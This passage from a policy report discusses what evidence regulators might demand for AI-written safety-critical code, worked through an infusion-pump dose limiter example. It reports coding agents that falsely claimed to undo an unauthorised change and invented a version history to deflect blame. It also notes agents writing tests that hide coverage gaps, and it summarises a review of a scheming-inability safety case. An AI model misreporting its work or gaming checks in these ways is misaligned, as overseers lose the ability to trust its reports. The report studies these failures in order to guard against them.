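The condition about gaming matters because developers and agents adapt to whatever a regulator measures. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) worked with the car supplier AUMOVIO and scored 574 C functions with automatic checkers for risky patterns. The company's own production code averaged 2.45 breaches of the coding rules per function, while the models' code averaged between 1.22 and 1.80. The models' code was not necessarily safer. It had fewer reported breaches because it checked every memory address just before using it, whereas the engineers often omitted this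 check because another part of the program had already made it. A regulator who set a maximum number of breaches would encourage redundant checks, which take up memory and make a program's timing harder to analyse. In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the human code had the fewest coding-rule breaches.

### How common kinds of evidence fare

| Evidence | Would it look different if the software were unsafe? | Cost | Can an outsider check it? | Is it hard to game? |
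|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Rarely | Very low if automatic | Yes, if nobody can edit the log | No |
| Coverage figures | Gaps are informative, high totals are not | Low | Yes, by rerunning the tests | No |
| Independently written tests | Yes, unless the testers share the author's mistake | Moderate | Yes | Fairly, if the agent cannot see them |
| Fault seeding | It measures the checks, not the product | Moderate | Yes, if the outsider chooses the faults | Fairly, if the faults are secret and realistic |
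| Statistical tests | Yes, down to a known failure rate | Low in simulation, high on real devices | Yes, with a fresh sample | Yes, for accidental faults |
| Proofs | Yes, for the property in the specification | Falling, though specifications still take work | Yes, by rerunning the checker | Yes, if the author cannot weaken the specification |
| Tests of a monitor | Yes, for the harm it measures | Low if the monitor is small | Yes | Yes |
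| Staged release | Only for frequent failures that someone notices | Low, but it exposes users | With access to the records | Partly |
| Incident reports | Yes, but often after harm | Low | Partly | No, since silence looks like safety |

Provenance records are easy to keep and help engineers decide what else to check, though they do little to show that a program is safe. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend logging the prompts, the context, the model's identity and the analysers' reports. The development tools should write this log, because an agent's own account may be false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorised change when it had not, and another that invented a version history to deflect blame for a crash.

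A regulator can ask which lines of code the requirements-based tests did not reach, and why each was missed, which is more useful than a coverage percentage. An AI agent can still write tests to hide these gaps, so someone has to check that the tests came from the requirements.

Fault seeding, in which someone plants known faults before a review or test campaign, also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults remain. If the campaign finds 18 of 20 planted faults and nine real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 9 × 20/18, or ten, so one probably remains. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, so it will be too low if the planted faults are too obvious.

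Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but only if someone can trace the cause. In the infusion pump reports that the FDA reviewed for its guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), manufacturers sometimes listed the problem as "unknown". Later analysis traced many of these cases to problems that the manufacturers could have corrected during design. The agency also compares reports from the field with the arguments in a manufacturer's safety case.

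No item in the table is enough on its own. Wei and colleagues note that certification needs other things besides proofs, including validated requirements, independence, version control and a review of the assurance case.

### Recording doubts about unknown failures

Developers can record the reasons why their evidence might mislead them, even though they cannot list failure modes they have not imagined. Bloomfield and Rushby call these reasons defeaters, and their proposed method, Assurance 2.0, makes them part of the safety case. A defeater may weaken the link between the evidence and a claim, as when testers checked an older version of the software, or it may be evidence that the claim is false.

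Bloomfield and Rushby's example starts with a report that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so they change the claim to N successive successes with no other failures. They then ask whether the test oracle was sound, whether the testers followed the procedure and whether they tested the software that will ship. The argument also needs a claim that these are the only sources of doubt. If nobody can support that claim, Bloomfield and Rushby add an entry called "other doubts", which keeps the gap visible to whoever approves the system.

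For each doubt, the developer must show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or state what doubt remains and have someone accept the risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported while a doubt about it stands. It also has a category for doubts about the world outside the developer's control, and suggests managing some of them by monitoring the safety case while the system is in use.

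Statistical tests and monitors can each reduce the "other doubts" entry, though not to zero, even when nobody has identified the failures it covers. The tests put an upper limit on how often failures of any kind occur in ordinary use, and a monitor limits the harm from any failure it can detect.

If several sub-claims together imply the main claim, the doubt about the main claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the sub-claims. Five sub-claims that are each 99% certain therefore guarantee only 95% confidence in the main claim. To guarantee 99%, the developer would have to reduce the doubt about each sub-claim to 0.2%.

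In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for recording each doubt. They drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers. A completed card states what the doubt is, who raised it and when, where in the system it applies, why it matters and how the developer has dealt with it. It also gives the remaining risk and the events that should reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records let developers game an audit and project false confidence. They have tried the cards on only two systems, so it is unclear whether the cards improve audits.

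### The charge of confirmation bias

A safety case is an argument for a conclusion its author wants to reach. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argues that this leads authors to overlook contrary evidence and that reviewers share this bias. She adds that regulators cannot be experts in every kind of argument an applicant might choose, and that the approach needs more government staff and money than is practical in many countries, including the United States. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Civil aviation, which has one of the best safety records, relies on detailed rules instead.

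*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft and its crew of 14. He found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a natural concern. To address it, they make the search for doubts part of the work, partly by having another team write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The countercase needs only one strong objection to succeed.

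*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) tests a published safety case by looking for counterexamples. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because people under ordinary oversight cannot cause such harm without exceptional stealth. The reviewers found two counterexamples in ordinary software, and nobody had hidden anything in either case. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

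The review took six people about four person-months. It shows that a deliberate search can find serious gaps that the authors left, but Bloomfield helped to design both the method and the review. Nobody knows how many gaps the team missed. The review also doesn't show that safety cases prevent accidents. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) find little empirical evidence that they do, but say the same of most safety activities. They consider the worry about confirmation bias credible but reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that developers always write safety cases at the end of a project.

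Accident statistics do not settle the dispute. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* singles out Leveson's "bold statement" that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Drilling for oil and flying airliners differ in too many ways for that comparison to isolate the effect of regulation. Leveson herself calls it "dicey at best" to link countries' accident rates to how they regulate.

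A regulator can reduce the danger by requiring a fixed minimum of evidence that no argument can replace, and by using the safety case to look for what that minimum misses. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their own list of risks before they read the developer's.

### One pump at two integrity levels

In an example made up for this report, a coding agent writes two programs for a hospital's infusion pumps. The first, a dose limiter, checks each programmed dose against a library that holds a soft and a hard limit for each drug. If the dose is above the soft limit, the program shows an alert that the nurse can override, and if it is above the hard limit, the program blocks the infusion. The second, a usage dashboard, runs on an office computer and shows how long each pump has run.

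Limiters do fail in practice. RecallCheck's *ICU Medical Plum Duo* (2025) reproduces a recall notice for 1,701 pumps, issued after internal tests found a workflow that could bypass the maximum-dose alert. In April 2026 a manufacturer warned hospitals that its pump might not show a soft-limit alert before delivery started, which the FDA attributes to a software design change. Claims about a limiter therefore have to cover every route through the menus, and the evidence for them has to be updated when the software changes.

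| Claim for the dose limiter | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What calls for fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No infusion starts above the hard limit, whichever menus the nurse uses | A proof that every path to the motor passes the limit check; a pharmacist and an engineer approve the specification | The specification may omit a path, such as a restart after a power cut | A change to the limiter, menus, compiler or proof checker |
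| The soft-limit alert appears before the nurse can confirm | Tests of every workflow on a real pump, by testers who have not seen the code | Nurses may override alerts without reading them | A change to the screens; a rise in overrides |
| The limiter converts units correctly for all but one prescription in 10,000 | 46,000 random prescriptions from several hospitals, all matching a separate calculator that pharmacists have checked | The records may lack new drugs or units | A change to the conversion code; a new kind of drug or ward |
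| A separate cut-off stops 99% of infusions that exceed the hard limit anyway | 300 forced overdoses without a miss | The library may contain a wrong limit | A change to the sensor, motor or cut-off; any real miss |
| The code does nothing that the requirements do not explain | An engineer who did not direct the agent reads all 600 lines | Someone may have disguised a trigger as an ordinary mistake | Any changed line |
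| No unforeseen failure causes serious harm | The cut-off; release to one ward first; reports of every unexplained alarm or dose | Rare failures that the cut-off cannot detect | An incident that matches no doubt on record |

At the speeds used in earlier examples, the prescriptions take 77 minutes to run and the code takes three hours to read. Writing the specification and testing real pumps take most of the effort.

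The doubt about the drug library should have its own card, because the limiter and the cut-off both use the library. If someone enters a limit of 50 instead of 5.0, both will allow the overdose, so their failure rates can't be multiplied as if they were independent. The hospital can have two pharmacists enter every limit separately. Both could still copy the same misprint, so the card should be reopened whenever the hospital changes its source for the limits.

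The dashboard needs much less evidence.

| Claim for the usage dashboard | Evidence | Remaining doubt | What calls for fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot change a pump's settings | The network lets it read but not write; an outsider tries forbidden commands from its account and all fail | The pump's network software may have a flaw | A change to permissions; a new function that sends data to pumps |
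| It shows the right running time for at least 95% of pumps | The agent's own tests; a hand check of 60 random pumps against their logs, with no errors | Rare errors, which the hospital accepts | A new log format; repeated complaints |
| It reveals no patient data | It receives only pump numbers and times; a security scan | Staff may type names into a notes field | Any new data field |
| Nobody relies on it for treatment or maintenance | Interviews with staff after a month | Habits may change slowly | Staff start using it to decide which pumps to service |

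The claim that the dashboard cannot change a pump's settings needs strong evidence, because the other requirements can be relaxed only if it is true. If it is, nobody has to read the dashboard's code line by line or prove anything about it. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly require less at lower integrity levels by weakening claims or accepting less evidence, but they keep every sub-claim the argument needs. The FDA recommends matching a pump's safety argument to the pump's risk and complexity and to how familiar its risks are.

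### After a change of code or model

If the agent edits the limiter, the old results apply only to the parts that the edit could not have affected. Showing which parts those are may take longer than repeating the automatic checks, so the team might as well rerun the proof and all 46,000 prescriptions. Tests on real pumps are slower, which is a reason to group changes into a few releases. The FDA also expects most changes to infusion pumps to need a new submission, so changing the limiter every night would be impractical.

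If the team replaces the model but keeps the code, the evidence about the limiter still holds. What the team knew about the old model doesn't carry over to the new one, including which faults it tended to leave and how many planted faults it caught as a reviewer. The team should measure these again before it relies on the new model's work.

In the earlier calculation, an assessor whose confidence in the author fell from 0.9 to 0.5 needed about 5,100 more clean tests. Running them takes under nine minutes at ten tests a second, but seven months on a single real pump at an hour per test.

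Strong checks also make the choice of model matter less. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 during his project and saw no change in quality, which he attributes to the prover that checked both models' output. This was one supervisor's impression, not a controlled comparison. But if the limiter were itself a trained model, retraining it would change the product, and the team would have to test its behaviour again.

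Some changes happen outside the software, as when a hospital starts using the pumps for newborn babies. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. It is best to write these conditions before release, because after an incident people may try to explain it away.

### Objections to heavier demands

Gathering extra evidence takes time, during which hospitals may keep using worse software written by people. Suppose an old limiter causes 100 harmful failures in a million infusions a year. A model-written replacement would cause ten if it is as good as it looks, but 1,000 if it has a serious fault. Delaying the replacement by a year would lead to 90 more failures if it is good and prevent 900 if it is faulty. Installing it at once would therefore cause fewer failures on average if the chance of a serious fault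 is below one in 11.

That objection is strong against a year of paperwork that would look the same for either limiter, but weak against random testing, because 4,600 tests would expose the faulty one with 99% probability in under eight minutes. The hospital can also run the same tests on the old limiter, which may never have been tested this way.

Requiring more evidence for AI-generated software could also encourage developers to hide their use of AI. This would be easy because, as Innolitics notes, the FDA never sees a device's code. A rule that adds no work when developers disclose AI use would remove much of this incentive. They would have to provide the same evidence for any code that nobody had checked, whether or not they disclosed that AI wrote it.

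Fixed costs favour large firms. If the limiter's evidence costs $300,000, it adds $3 to each pump for a company that sells 100,000, and $600 for one that sells 500. Cheaper tools may narrow the gap. Philipp spent about 16 hours supervising the work and €150 on computing for two encryption schemes and a prototype network program, although the proofs mostly showed that the software would not crash, not that its results were correct.

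The cost of assessors is harder to reduce. In Britain, a government taskforce reported that people in the industry see nuclear regulation as slow, inefficient and costly. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, writes that qualified staff are scarce and suggests licensing one common reactor design for a whole series of plants. A medical regulator could similarly approve a standard specification and a public set of test prescriptions for dose limiters, which small firms could reuse.

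A regulator should not require evidence that nobody can produce, such as a list of every unknown failure mode, an exact explanation of why a model chose one data type over another, or tests showing that a new flight controller fails less than once in a billion hours. But a claim isn't true just because the evidence for it is impossible to get. The developer can add a cut-off, restrict where people use the product, or claim less for it. If none of these makes the risk acceptable, the developer should delay the product's release.

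A regulator who starts leniently may find it hard to become stricter. After finding common problems in infusion pumps, the FDA published draft guidance in April 2010 that asked for more evidence. The final version was announced in December 2014, more than four and a half years later, and was not binding (Federal Register, 2014). The draft may have changed manufacturers' behaviour in the meantime, so patients did not necessarily go without protection for that whole period. Strict rules can also be hard to relax. Bishop cites criticism that nuclear operators are reluctant to push back when a regulator asks for more.

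This worry applies most to evidence that developers cannot recreate later. A regulator can decide in 2028 to require random tests of a limiter from 2026, because the program still exists. But nobody can recover prompts, transcripts and approvals that a company deleted, or rerun a model that the vendor has withdrawn. It therefore makes sense to require these records early, since they take little effort to keep, and to wait for better evidence of the value of more demanding tests before requiring them.

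### Authorship, risk and reliance on unchecked output

A rule about AI-generated software needs a trigger, meaning a condition that brings the extra duty into force. The simplest trigger is that a model wrote the code. EASA prefers to match the assurance effort to the safety risk and to how far people rely on the AI, with a possible exemption for tools whose output someone fully verifies. Adelard also grades AI components by the consequences of a failure and by whether a monitor or a person would detect it. The two kinds of trigger give different results for ordinary code:

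| Software | Extra evidence if authorship is the trigger? | Extra evidence if risk and unchecked output are the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| A limiter that a model wrote and nobody checked | Yes | Yes |
| A limiter that a model wrote and independent engineers fully verified | Yes | No |
| A limiter from a human contractor that nobody checked | No | Yes |
| A dashboard that a model wrote | Yes | Little or none |
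| A human-written limiter that a model partly edited | Depends on how much editing counts | Depends on who checked the result |

In these cases, who wrote the software is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. A rule based on authorship would add work for a harmless dashboard and exempt the contractor's unchecked limiter. It also becomes harder to apply as people and models edit the same files.

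A rule that applies whenever a company used a model has one advantage: the company can usually say whether it used one, while people can dispute whether code was "fully verified". An engineer who approved 40,000 lines in an hour may call them verified. A risk-based rule therefore has to define checking by what the checkers did, such as how many planted faults they found, rather than by whether someone signed off.

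Regulators also have a reason to record what wrote the software, even if this triggers no extra work. If ten manufacturers use the same model to write their pumps' limiters, all ten limiters may contain the same fault, and a regulator who assesses one pump at a time could miss the pattern. With a record of the model version, the regulator would know which other pumps to examine when the fault appears in one.
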